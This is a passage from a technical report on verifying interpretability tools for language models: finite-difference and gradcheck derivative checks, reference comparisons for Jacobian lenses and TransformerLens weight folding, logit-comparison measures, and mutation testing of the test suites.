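Tests on a very small model can still miss errors. Many programs compute the rows of J in groups to save time, and a model with two coordinates fits into a single group. If each group holds eight rows, a model of width ten would test both the move to a second group and the handling of an incomplete one. A small model in 32-bit numbers also can't test what happens when a hook converts 16-bit activations, or when a large model's activations vary so much in size that rounding erases small differences. A test on a CPU can't detect a fault that occurs only on a GPU.

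Small linear models also make the Jacobian lens look more accurate than it is on real models. Without attention between positions, every prompt gives the same Jacobian, so the average describes the later layers perfectly. In a real model, the Jacobians differ between prompts, and a program can average them correctly and still produce a matrix that describes none of them well.

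## How are derivatives checked on a real model?

A tester can measure the effects of a full-size model's Jacobian without deriving the matrix. She changes an activation slightly, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. This method, called finite differences, uses only forward runs, so it doesn't depend on the backpropagation code under test.

### The central difference and its two errors

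Let F be the part of the model that turns an activation h into the final residual stream. The tester picks a direction v and a small step ε, and computes the central difference:

(F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)) / 2ε

The result should be close to Jv. In the two-layer linear model from the previous section, J has rows (1, 1) and (2, 3). With h = (1, 2), v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the two runs give (3.1, 8.2) and (2.9, 7.8). Their difference divided by 0.2 is (1, 2), the first column of J. A program that transposes J gives (1, 1), which is a relative error of 45%.

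The match is exact here because the model is linear. For a curved function f of one number, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ε) = f + εf′ + ε²f″/2 + ε³f‴/6 + …

f(x − ε) = f − εf′ + ε²f″/2 − ε³f‴/6 + …

Subtracting the two lines and dividing by 2ε leaves f′ + ε²f‴/6, plus smaller terms. The extra term is the truncation error, which grows as ε². A one-sided difference, (f(x + ε) − f(x))/ε, needs one fewer run per direction, but the f″ term doesn't cancel, so the error grows as ε. For x³ at x = 1, where the derivative is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.01 with the central formula and 3.31 with the one-sided formula.

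Truncation alone would favour the smallest possible step. But the computer also rounds each value of f, by up to u|f|, where u is the largest relative rounding error of the number format. Dividing by 2ε turns the errors in the two values into an error of up to u|f|/ε in the derivative. This error grows as the step shrinks, and it grows with the size of f itself. Adding 1,000 to x³, for example, doesn't change the derivative but uses up digits. A computer that keeps seven digits, about as many as a 32-bit number holds, then gives these estimates:

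| Step ε | Exact arithmetic | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | 3.0001 | 3.00 |
| 0.0002 | 3.00000004 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 3.00000001 | 0 |

At the smallest step, both values round to 1001.000, and the function seems not to respond at all.

The total error is roughly ε²|f‴|/6 + u|f|/ε, and it is smallest when

ε³ = 3u|f| / |f‴|

For plain x³ at x = 1, this gives:

| Number format | Best step | Relative error at that step |
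|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.12 | up to 2 × 10⁻² |
| 32-bit | 0.003 | up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64-bit | 0.000004 | up to 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Testers therefore prefer 64-bit (double-precision) numbers. If f is 1,000 times larger and its derivatives stay the same, the best step is ten times larger. A real model is less accurate than the table shows because it rounds in every layer, not just at the end.

### Errors measured on language models

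The developer of the GPT-2 reimplementation mentioned earlier compared its derivatives with finite differences using 64-bit numbers. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. With 32-bit numbers, GPT-2's large activations in late layers had obscured the small differences.

*JLence* ran the same kind of check using 32-bit numbers on two Qwen and two Gemma models, and reports errors of 0.5% to 2.1%. Errors this small rule out a transposed matrix. They also rule out the all-zero Jacobian that its developer feared on Apple hardware, which would give an error of 100%. A fault that changes the Jacobian by only 1% could still go unnoticed.

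On Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the four models, the error grew as the step ε shrank, from 0.5% at ε = 0.1 to 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. These increases, about 14-fold and then 5-fold, fit rounding error much better than truncation error. Each tenfold cut in the step should make rounding error ten times larger, but truncation error a hundred times smaller. The developer's F adds up final activations, which are larger in this model than in the smaller ones. With a tiny step, the two sums agree in most of their digits, so subtracting them leaves mainly rounding noise.

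A tester who had tried only ε = 0.001 might have rejected a correct Jacobian, or raised the tolerance to 40% to make the test pass, which would let real bugs through. Trying several step sizes avoids both mistakes, because truncation and rounding errors change with the step size. If the code's answer is 20% too large, the error instead stays near 20% over a wide range of step sizes.

JLence also produces some of its lens readouts with finite differences, which compute J_ℓh without building the matrix J_ℓ. In those experiments, a poorly chosen step size would distort the results as well as the test.

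Switching to 64-bit numbers isn't always possible. Gemma 2 9B takes up about 34 GB in 32-bit numbers, so it would need about 68 GB in 64-bit, and the developer's computer has only 64 GB of memory. The developer can instead run the same fitting code in 64-bit on a smaller model from the same family, and then do only a rougher check on the large model.

### PyTorch's gradcheck

PyTorch's gradcheck function automates the comparison. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) explains that the function builds the whole Jacobian twice. It computes the matrix column by column with central differences, changing one input entry at a time, and row by row with backpropagation, starting from one output entry at a time. It then compares the two matrices entry by entry.

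PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* has a default step of 10⁻⁶, a relative tolerance of 0.001 and an absolute tolerance of 0.00001. An entry of 0.5 may therefore be off by about 0.0005, and an entry of 0.00001 passes even if the program returns zero. The Jacobian lens averages derivatives, which makes entries small. If the derivatives in a 128-token prompt add up to 0.05 for some entry, dividing by the 8,256 pairs of positions leaves 0.000006, which is below the absolute tolerance, so it is safer to test the sum before dividing.

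The default settings of PyTorch's gradcheck assume 64-bit inputs. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a user found that a linear layer failed the test with 32-bit numbers. Near 1, these numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so the default step of 10⁻⁶ spans only about eight of them. A reply suggested a step of 0.001 or 0.0001, but the user reported that only 0.01 worked. A linear layer has no truncation error, so a larger step only reduces the effect of rounding. Switching to 64-bit inputs at first caused a crash because the layer's weights were still 32-bit.

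Correct code can fail gradcheck for other reasons too:

- Functions with a sharp corner have no single derivative there. At zero, the central difference of ReLU is 0.5, while PyTorch's derivative is 0.
- By default, repeated derivative calculations on the same input must match exactly, so any randomness in them causes a failure.
- If a program uses PyTorch's `expand` to copy one vector across all positions, the copies share memory, and changing one entry changes them all.

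Building the full matrix J is slow, taking 8,192 forward runs and 4,096 backward passes for a single position in Olmo 3 7B. Gradcheck's fast mode instead compares a single number, wᵀJu, where w and u are random vectors. This takes two forward runs to estimate Ju and one backward pass to compute wᵀJ.

Once the test has a tolerance, it can miss some discrepancies, although PyTorch's documentation says it is enough to catch any. At a width of 4,096, each entry of the unit vector u is typically about 1/64, so an error in one entry of J shrinks by about that factor. Most of the bugs in this report affect the whole matrix, and a few random pairs of vectors should expose them.

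A tester who writes her own version must use two different vectors. For any J, uᵀJu equals uᵀJᵀu, so a test with w = u can't detect a transpose. With the matrix above and u = (0.6, 0.8), both J and its transpose give 3.72.

### Checking one backward pass against the full matrix

Backpropagation computes wᵀJ, a vector-Jacobian product, in a single pass. The row-by-row method described earlier repeats this pass for every output coordinate, but many tools need only one combination of rows. For instance, steering towards one word requires one lens vector, which the program can get by setting w to that word's unembedding row. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a related method that measures how each input token influences a prediction. One variant targets the logit of a chosen word.

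To test this shortcut, the programmer computes the full Jacobian once on a small example and multiplies it by w. With the same J and w = (2, 1), both methods must give (4, 5), whereas multiplying w by the transpose of J gives (3, 7). *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a difference of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ between the shortcut and the full calculation. Another developer, who fitted the lens on GPT-2 medium, compared the fitting code with PyTorch's Jacobian function on a toy model and found a difference below 10⁻⁶.

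These results show that the shortcut agrees with the longer calculation, but both rely on backpropagation, so they can share a fault. In the earlier example with two positions, a program that accidentally holds the attention weight fixed gets 0.5 from both calculations instead of 1. A central difference with ε = 0.1 gives 0.9996, because the attention weight changes in the forward runs.

### No gradient from later positions to earlier ones

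Because tokens can't affect earlier positions, backpropagation from the final vector at position 5 must give a gradient of exactly zero at position 6 and beyond. The Olmo developer reports that no gradient leaked to those later positions.

In the three-position example from the previous section, the attention layer contributes gradients of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 times M to the three positions when we start from position 2. A program that confuses source and target positions gets 0, 1/2 and 1/4 instead. The test catches this mistake because the value at position 3 isn't zero. A program that returns zeros everywhere would pass the test, so the tester should also check that the gradients at the allowed positions aren't all zero.

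The test has to compute derivatives for one target position at a time, which the fitting code normally doesn't do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the formula restricts the average to t′ ≥ t, but the pseudocode sums over every target position. The two agree only because the derivatives for t′ < t are zero. In a model such as BERT, whose tokens can also attend to later ones, the same code would include the effects of later tokens on earlier positions without raising an error.

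### Testing attribution patching with small patches

Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the results of activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calls the run that supplies the activations "clean" and the run that receives them "corrupted". The researcher chooses a metric m, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and computes its gradient in the corrupted run. The estimated effect of patching an activation a is then

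gradient · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Ordinary patching needs a separate forward run for each patch. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward runs and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The estimate can be poor even when the code is right. On GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it worked well for attention head outputs but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change. A mismatch with ordinary patching is therefore not enough to tell whether the code has a bug.

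Shrinking the patch separates the two explanations. Instead of the full clean activation, the tester writes

a_corrupted + ε(a_clean − a_corrupted)

and multiplies the estimate by ε as well. As ε approaches zero, the true effect divided by the estimated effect must approach 1, wherever the estimate isn't zero.

Suppose the metric depends on a single number as m = 4a − a², with a = 1 in the corrupted run and a = 4 in the clean run. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate for the full patch is 2 × 3 = 6. The true effect is −3. The last column of the table shows the ratio for a program that subtracts in the wrong order and computes corrupted minus clean:

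| ε | True effect | Ratio, correct code | Ratio, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.0591 | 0.985 | −0.985 |

With the full-size patch, only the faulty program predicts the right direction. Smaller patches are needed to tell which program has the bug, because a limit of −1 as the patch shrinks means the sign is reversed.

Other limits indicate other faults. The ratio approaches 0 if the patch never reaches the model. In this example, it approaches −0.5 if the program takes the gradient from the clean run, where the gradient is −4. If a hook patches only the first of eight similar prompts, the average ratio approaches 1/8.

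When the estimate is zero, the tester can check that the true effect divided by ε approaches zero. Rounding limits how small ε can be, as it does for the central difference. In bfloat16, logits between 8 and 16 can only be stored in steps of 0.0625, so the effect of 0.0591 in the last row could be lost to rounding. Patching with both ε and −ε and taking half the difference allows larger steps. In this example, this gives a ratio of exactly 1 at ε = 0.1.

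Once the ratio approaches 1, any remaining mismatch at full size comes from the model's curvature, not a wrong gradient. Nanda attributes much of the error for the residual stream to normalisation, which makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the whole stream.

### The right derivative of the wrong function

A derivative check confirms that the program correctly differentiates the function the programmer coded, but not that this function is the intended one. If a hook records the vector entering a block instead of the one leaving it, and the finite-difference code changes the vector at the same place, the two results still agree. In the two-layer model, both would give the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), which form the correct Jacobian of the second layer alone.

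The choice of target has the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Finite differences would match the code for either target. Gurnee and colleagues also tried combining prompts with a median instead of a mean, and a check on each prompt's Jacobian would pass either way. For these reasons, all four of the Olmo developer's mistakes could have passed such checks.

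The check can also reject code that works as intended, such as the lens variant with fixed attention patterns. For that variant, the forward runs must also use stored attention weights, or the two results will differ.

Writing the finite-difference code separately helps reveal some of these errors. For a lens at the output of block 12, the tester can change the activation with a pre-hook on block 13 and read the result from the input of the module that follows the target block. If the fitting code uses the input of block 12 by mistake, the two derivatives won't match. This works only if the tester chooses the layers from the written method and not from the code. The check covers how the program averages over positions and prompts only if she also applies the written averaging rule to her own measurements.

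## How is a tool compared with a reference formula or implementation?

To check whether she coded the right function, the tester needs a reference that someone wrote separately from the tool, since a derivative check can't show this. The reference can be the original model, a published result, or a slow, literal implementation of the formula.

### Fast code against the literal formula

Fast code often looks quite different from the formula it computes. *JLence*, for example, computes the Jacobian lens without handling the pairs of positions one by one. It adds the same vector of zeros to the residual stream at every position of a layer, sums one coordinate of the final vector over all positions, and backpropagates from that sum. The gradient with respect to the added vector is one row of the Jacobian, summed over all pairs.

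A literal version loops over prompts, target positions, source positions and coordinates, as the formula is written. If each backward pass starts from one coordinate at one target position, a 128-token prompt in Olmo 3 7B takes 524,288 passes instead of 4,096. A six-token prompt in a random model with eight coordinates takes only 48. On that small model, the literal and faster versions should give the same matrix, apart from rounding.

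The shortcut makes some mistakes easier to make. Suppose the lens should exclude the first position as a source. In the earlier model with three positions and fixed attention weights, the correct average is then I + 0.625M. A programmer who adds the vector at all three positions but divides by the two that count gets 1.5I + 1.5M. The literal loop gives the right answer because it explicitly skips the first position.

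Splitting the work between computers needs the same check. The README of *jacobian-lens* suggests fitting on separate sets of prompts and merging the results. If an entry averages 1.0 over 3 prompts and 2.0 over 7 others, the merged value should be 1.7, but a merge that ignores the number of prompts gives 1.5. The test needs sets of unequal size, since both calculations give the same result when the sets are the same size. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a published lens, combines four sets of 250 prompts, so this mistake would not have affected it.

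### A rewritten model against the original

Some tools change the model. TransformerLens's older class, HookedTransformer, reimplements each model with the library's own components and by default rewrites the weights to make them easier to analyse. Its replacement, TransformerBridge, keeps the original Hugging Face weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Rewriting the weights should not change the model's predictions, and the tester can check this by comparing them with the original model's.

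*further comments*, TransformerLens's derivation of these steps, starts from LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their root mean square, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. A linear layer with weights W and bias B follows. Folding moves the gains and biases into that layer:

W_eff = diag(gain) · W

B_eff = B + bias · W

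For the residual vector (1, 3), subtracting the average gives (−1, 1), whose root mean square is already 1. With gains (2, 3) and biases (1, 0), LayerNorm returns (−1, 3). A linear layer with weights (1, 2) and bias 0.5 then gives −1 + 6 + 0.5 = 5.5. Folding the LayerNorm gains and biases into the linear layer changes its weights to (2, 6) and its bias to 1.5. Applied directly to (−1, 1), the folded layer also gives 5.5. A program that folds the gains but omits the LayerNorm biases gives 4.5.

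Centring removes parts of the weights that cannot affect the result. LayerNorm subtracts the average whenever a layer reads the residual stream, so the program can subtract the average from everything that layers write there. A stored vector of (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1), but every later layer reads the same values. The program can also centre the unembedding, which subtracts the same number from all logits at a position. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities stay the same.

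TransformerLens also moves each attention head's value bias, a constant the head adds to the information it copies, into the bias of the whole attention layer. Attention weights sum to 1, so this constant always contributes the same amount to the layer's output.

| Quantity | After correct rewriting |
|---|---|
| Probabilities and loss | Same |
| Difference between two logits | Same |
| Attention probabilities | Same |
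| Individual logits | May change |
| Residual stream vectors and their lengths | May change |
| Outputs of single heads | May change |

The last two rows matter for experiments. A steering strength of 20% of the activation's length is 0.63 for (1, 3) but 0.28 for (−1, 1). Similarly, if a head raises a logit by 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from its value bias, setting the head's values to zero lowers the logit by 0.8 in the original model but by 0.5 in the rewritten one. Both programs are correct, so anyone reproducing an ablation needs to know which version of the weights it used.

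TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the original weights for comparing logits with Hugging Face and the rewritten weights for tracing which components contribute to a logit. Turning the mode on overwrites the weights, and undoing this requires reloading the model, so the tester should save the original outputs first. The `no_processing` option adds the old hook names without changing the weights. If the outputs are right with this option and wrong without it, the fault is in the rewriting. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing module* describes tests that switch on each rewriting step alone and in combination.

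### Choosing a measure for logits

Since correct rewriting can shift every logit, the measure of agreement has to ignore such shifts but notice real changes. Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models, uses mean absolute error, cosine distance (one minus the cosine) and KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. For reference logits of 5, 3 and 1, the measures behave very differently:

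| Change | New logits | Mean absolute error | Cosine | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring, which is harmless | 2, 0, −2 | 3 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Logits doubled by mistake | 10, 6, 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Two words exchanged by mistake | 5, 1, 3 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

Here the cosine rejects the harmless change and accepts the doubling, and comparing only the most likely word would accept all three. KL divergence suits this test, though words with tiny probabilities barely affect it. Subtracting the average from each set of logits and then comparing every entry would also catch errors in those words.

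The two models must also receive the same input. HookedTransformer puts a beginning-of-sequence token before the text by default, even for models trained without one, which shifts every position by one. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) warns that off-by-one position errors usually come from this setting. Passing both models the same list of token IDs instead of text prevents the mismatch.

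A reference model's outputs can also depend on how the model was loaded. In *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, Bakshi (2025) requested bfloat16 while loading one copy of a Hugging Face model and converted another copy after loading it. The copies' intermediate and final outputs differed, and Bakshi does not know why. A tester who loaded the reference one way and the tool's model the other could mistake such a difference for a bug in the tool.

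For small mismatches, TransformerLens' *Contributing* recommends the 64-bit test described earlier. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* says that a mismatch of about 0.001 or more nearly always comes from one of a few recurring bugs. It recommends using 32-bit numbers and the plain attention routine in both models, because faster routines can hide bugs.

A tolerance that works for an ordinary model in 32-bit numbers may reject a correct mixture-of-experts model in 16-bit numbers. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many small networks, so a tiny rounding difference can select a different network and change the logits much more. In TransformerLens's test of Mixtral in 16-bit numbers, the absolute logit error had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

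### Conventions of particular models

A rewriting that is correct for GPT-2 can be wrong for another model. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMS normalisation, which doesn't subtract the average. It turns (1, 3) into about (0.45, 1.34) but leaves the centred version, (−1, 1), unchanged, so centring the residual stream would change the next layer's input. The instructions in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* are therefore to turn off centring and bias folding when folding RMS normalisation.

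Gemma adds one to each stored gain, so folding must use 1.2 for a stored value of 0.2. The program must then reset the stored value to 0, which gives a gain of 1. A programmer used to Llama might reset it to 1, which gives a gain of 2. In the final normalisation, this mistake doubles the logits before any soft-cap. The ranking of words stays the same, but the model becomes far too confident.

Gemma also multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the model's width, a factor of about 60 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The Hugging Face embedding layer already applies this factor. If the tool applies it again, the embeddings are 60 times too large relative to what later layers add. TransformerLens's documentation warns of this double scaling and of the opposite mistake, where the rewritten weights lack the factor.

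Centring the unembedding leaves the output probabilities unchanged only when the softmax acts on the logits directly, and Gemma 2 applies a soft-cap first. In the earlier example with raw logits of 40 and 38, the soft-cap makes the first word about 1.7 times as likely as the second. If these are the only two words, centring turns the raw logits into 1 and −1, which the soft-cap hardly changes, and the ratio rises to 7.4.

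JLence avoids several of these errors by using the model's own final normalisation module and unembedding weights. It still has to apply the soft-cap itself, and its comparison with the model's logits tests that step.

### What the libraries test

TransformerLens' `verify_models` program tests each supported model in phases. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, it compares the bridge with the original Hugging Face model, then with HookedTransformer, using both original and rewritten weights. It also scores the quality of generated text. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* describes comparing single parts, such as one attention layer, with default tolerances of 0.0001, which helps find where two models begin to differ.

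A model can pass without succeeding at every test. The contributing guide requires a score of 100% for the comparison with Hugging Face, but only 75% for the later comparisons with HookedTransformer, provided that the logits and loss match. A model never fails because of a low score for text quality. According to the guide, a model can also pass while its adapter, the code that maps it onto TransformerLens's names, still has a bug.

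HookedTransformer is also a weaker reference than it used to be. The guide says that its end-to-end tests are switched off because tests interfere with one another, so changes to it go in "essentially untested at the acceptance level". In May 2026, the automatic tests ran 66% of the code in its main file. On Apple hardware, the library tests only a model with about one million parameters in 32-bit precision, so researchers who use MPS should compare their own model's outputs with those from a CPU run.

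NNsight instead runs the original Hugging Face code, as Dumas explains, so there are no rewritten weights to verify. The researcher's code still depends on each model's names and output formats, however. nnterp, which is built on NNsight, tests these names and formats when it loads a model. Besides the checks on shapes and attention probabilities described earlier, it checks that skipping layers preserves causality. It also warns the user if nobody has run its tests with the installed versions of NNsight and transformers.

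Dumas calls these tests "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees". nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* gives an example of what they can miss. A model may transform its attention probabilities again after nnterp reads them. The recorded values then have the right shape, sum to 1 and affect the output, but differ from the ones the model finally uses.

pyvene, in which researchers write down an intervention as a configuration, also works on existing PyTorch models. With either NNsight or pyvene, a useful comparison is to write one edit by hand as a plain PyTorch hook and require the same logits from the library. This checks the researcher's own choice of layer and position, which a library's general tests can't cover.

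### The Olmo 3 lenses

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* fitted Jacobian lenses at 24 checkpoints to see how the lens changes as a model learns. The developer knew of no published lens for Olmo 3 to compare the results with directly, so they ran the same code on Qwen3.5-4B, which had a published lens.

That comparison exposed the four mistakes mentioned earlier, none of which had made the output look wrong, and led the developer to these conventions:

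- **Layer.** "Layer ℓ" means the vector leaving block ℓ, not the one entering it.
- **Target.** Derivatives run to the second-to-last block, which is number 30 in a model whose blocks are numbered 0 to 31.
- **Source positions.** The average leaves out the first four positions and the last one. In a 128-token prompt, 123 remain.
- **Averaging.** The program averages over positions within each prompt, then over prompts.

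The last position is a special case because it has no later positions to influence. Its sum over targets has only one term, which is close to the identity, while the sum for the first position in a 128-token prompt has 128 terms.

The order of averaging matters only when prompts differ in length. If one prompt has 123 valid positions and another has 23, averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives each prompt half the weight, while pooling all positions gives the longer one 84%. The lenses in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues come from sequences of equal length, so either method would have produced the same matrices.

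The code that recorded the wrong layer matched the published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The corrected code reached 0.9984 across 12 concept tokens, and the ratio of the vectors' lengths was 0.9985.

Some of the four conventions can vary between lenses. The Qwen3-8B lens mentioned above also follows Anthropic's code, but it skips 16 positions instead of 4 and targets the last block, which its settings list as the default. The README of *jacobian-lens* does not settle either point and refers to the fitting module for details. The number of skipped positions and the target block are best treated as settings that each lens file should record. On those two settings, the Olmo developer's early attempts were wrong only in that they differed from the comparison lens, whereas recording the wrong side of a block is an error under any settings.

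One reason to skip the first positions is that attention heads often attend to position 0 when no other token is relevant, and its activations can be unusual. The best number to skip is less clear. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* varied this number as one of five checks on its negative result, and the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens. On short prompts, the number skipped greatly affects how much data is left. In a 20-token prompt with the last token excluded, skipping 4 positions leaves 15 source positions, and skipping 16 leaves 3.

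### How close is close enough?

A cosine near 1 can hide a large difference. If two vectors have the same length and cosine c, the length of their difference, as a share of their own length, is √(2(1 − c)). Applied to the Olmo developer's figures, this gives:

| Comparison | Cosine | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model and trained model | 0.509 | 99% |
| Wrong layer and published lens | 0.96 | 28% |
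| Two separate samples of 25 prompts | 0.987 | 16% |
| Corrected code and published lens | 0.9984 | 6% |

The first row shows a further problem. An untrained model with random weights should have nothing in common with a trained one, yet the cosine is 0.509. The residual stream causes this, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and so passes the original through. For a direction v, the lens calculation gives

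Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

and the first term is the same for every model. Suppose the second terms of two models are perpendicular to v and to each other, and each is as long as v. The cosine between the full vectors is then exactly 0.5, although the models share nothing except v. The developer subtracted v before comparing, and the score of the untrained model fell to 0.008.

Subtracting v works only if the program sums over target positions. If it averages over pairs, it scales the whole matrix down, so for 128 tokens the passed-through part is about 0.0155v. Subtracting a full v then leaves about −0.98v in every result, which would give the two unrelated models in the example above a cosine above 0.999. The tester has to bring both matrices to the same scale before subtracting.

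The third row of the table gives the noise floor, the disagreement to expect from correct code that uses different prompts. The developer fitted the same checkpoint on two separate samples of 25 prompts and got a cosine of 0.987 between the two fits. A replication on new prompts that reaches 0.985 therefore shows no sign of a bug, but a score of 0.96 is reason to look for one. Developers need to measure the floor again for each model, layer and number of prompts, using the same version of the cosine as in the comparison.

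The corrected code did better than this floor, probably because the developer followed the published lens's recorded settings, including the corpus and the number of documents. Using the same prompts removes most of the sampling noise and makes the comparison much stricter, but the remaining 6% difference is still large enough to hide a small mistake. For example, including the last position of a 128-token prompt raises the number of sources from 123 to 124, which would probably change the average by about 1%. On a ten-token prompt, it raises the number from five to six, so short prompts are a much better test of whether the code handles the last position correctly.

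Cosine similarity also ignores scale. If one program averages over pairs and the other sums, the resulting lens can be 64.5 times too small and still have a cosine of 1 with the correct lens. The ratio of the two lenses' norms reveals this error. But the ratio is not enough by itself, because it can't detect a transposed matrix, which has the same norm as the original.

### When the reference is wrong too

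Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence when they share code or a misreading of the formula. Two lenses fitted with Anthropic's library will share any error in that library, so comparing them tests little more than the settings and the installation. JLence shares no code with Anthropic's library, so agreement between those two, after correcting for scale, would be stronger evidence. But developers working separately can still misread the formula in the same way. If two of them average over pairs because they think the formula requires it, their matrices will match each other and differ from Anthropic's by the factor of 64.5.

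Shared hardware creates the same problem. If a tester runs both the original model and the tool through a faulty MPS operation, both can return the same wrong logits.

The Olmo comparison has a milder weakness. The developer changed the code until it matched one published lens, so the final score of 0.9984 is not an independent test of those changes. Four such changes are unlikely to produce so close a match by luck, and comparing the code with a second published lens, for another model, would provide a fresh test. The comparison also used Qwen, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that affect only Olmo, such as a hook that behaves differently on Olmo's layers.

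References can contain bugs, and those bugs may go unfixed. Anthropic's README describes *jacobian-lens* as unmaintained and closed to contributions. TransformerLens has two systems that are meant to behave alike, and its contributing guide calls drift between them "a steady source of bugs". When a tool and its reference disagree, the tester should therefore run both on a small model whose Jacobian she has derived by hand. If both match that Jacobian, the disagreement probably comes from the settings or from how each program handles the real model.

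## How can one tell whether the tests would catch a bug?

If every test passes, the code may be right, or the tests may be too weak to detect what is wrong with it. Mutation testing checks the tests. The tester makes a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one deliberate error, then runs all the tests on it and records whether any fail. She repeats this with a new copy for each error. If a mutant passes every test, the tests would also miss that error in the real program.

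The tests have to pass on the unmodified code first, and the altered line has to run. *JLence*, for example, stores fitted Jacobians in files named after the model, and several of its scripts load these files to save time. If someone transposes J in the fitting code while an old file remains, those scripts will probably load the old, correct matrix. The tests will then seem to have missed the error, even though the altered line never ran.

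Tests can't detect some changes, called equivalent mutants, because they don't alter what the program does. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues note in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) that no general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants. For example, doubling J_ℓ doesn't change the output of a program that only displays the lens readout, because the readout doesn't depend on the scale of J_ℓ. If the program also steers with unscaled lens vectors, a test should catch the doubling.

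### Do planted errors predict real ones?

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski trace the reasoning behind the method to a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. The reasoning relies on the assumptions that programmers usually write nearly correct code, and that tests sensitive enough to catch every simple error will also catch more complex ones. The second assumption is called the coupling effect.

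Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they took a set of tests that missed it and added one test that exposed it. For 73% of the bugs, the added test also caught mutants that the original set had missed. Trying to catch those mutants would therefore have given a developer a reason to write such a test.

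Another 10% or so of the bugs would have required better kinds of planted errors, such as swapped arguments. One of these bugs was in a formula containing (2π)^(−dim/2). Java rounded −3/2 to −1 because both numbers were integers, so for dim = 3 the factor was 0.159 instead of 0.063. The factor was correct for even dimensions, so a test that used only those would have missed the bug.

The remaining 17% matched no mutant that Just and colleagues could suggest. In most of these cases, the developers had used the wrong algorithm, and a small change to correct code doesn't imitate that mistake. Misreading the formula for the Jacobian lens can lead to this kind of error.

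Papadakis and colleagues found that the link between catching mutants and catching real bugs is weaker than it looks, because a larger set of tests catches more of both. In their C and Java programs, the correlation between the share of mutants caught and the detection of real bugs was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, but it fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when they compared test sets of equal size.

The test sets that caught the most mutants were still better at finding bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of test sets with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top sets were more likely to detect a bug, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. Only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real bug, but half of the bugs had at least one very close match. For an interpretability tool, a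 short list of errors that people have made is therefore likely to be more useful than a high score on thousands of automatically generated mutants.

A hand-made list of bugs may make the tests look worse than they are. Andrews (2005) concluded that bugs planted by hand seem harder to detect than real bugs, while automatically generated bugs, called mutants, resemble real ones. According to Just and colleagues, the real bugs in that study all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines.

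Ahmed and colleagues studied 86 real faults in deep-learning programs. They trained each model five times and measured how often each test input exposed the real fault and how often it exposed a mutant, a version with a deliberately introduced error. Coupling strength is the overlap between these two sets of probabilities, divided by the mutant's total. Suppose two inputs expose the mutant with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, and each exposes the fault with probability 0.6. Adding the smaller probability for each input gives an overlap of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and dividing that by the mutant's total of 1.2 gives a coupling strength of 0.83. The median strength was about 0.6 for the best kinds of errors planted in training code or data, and about 0.5 for the best kinds of changes to trained weights.

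The figures from that study don't carry over to interpretability tools, because a test there was an input that a classifier got wrong, not a check on code. By analogy, though, an error planted in the code that fits J_ℓ is probably more realistic than noise added to the finished matrix.

### Seven errors in the Jacobian lens and its swap

The table shows which tests catch seven errors in a program that fits a Jacobian lens and swaps two concepts. The entries follow from the small examples worked through earlier, and they assume these versions of the tests:

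- The null-operation tests patch a run with its own activations and run the swap with the identity permutation.
- The read-back check uses two overlapping lens vectors and reads their coordinates from the input of the next block.
- The analytic oracle is the hand-derived J_ℓ of a tiny model that uses the library's own layers. The layers have different weights, and attention mixes positions.
- The finite-difference check tests the Jacobian for one prompt on the real model. It changes the activation at the point where the fitting code records it.
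- The reference comparison checks the directions and lengths of the rows of W_U J_ℓ against a published lens for the same model.

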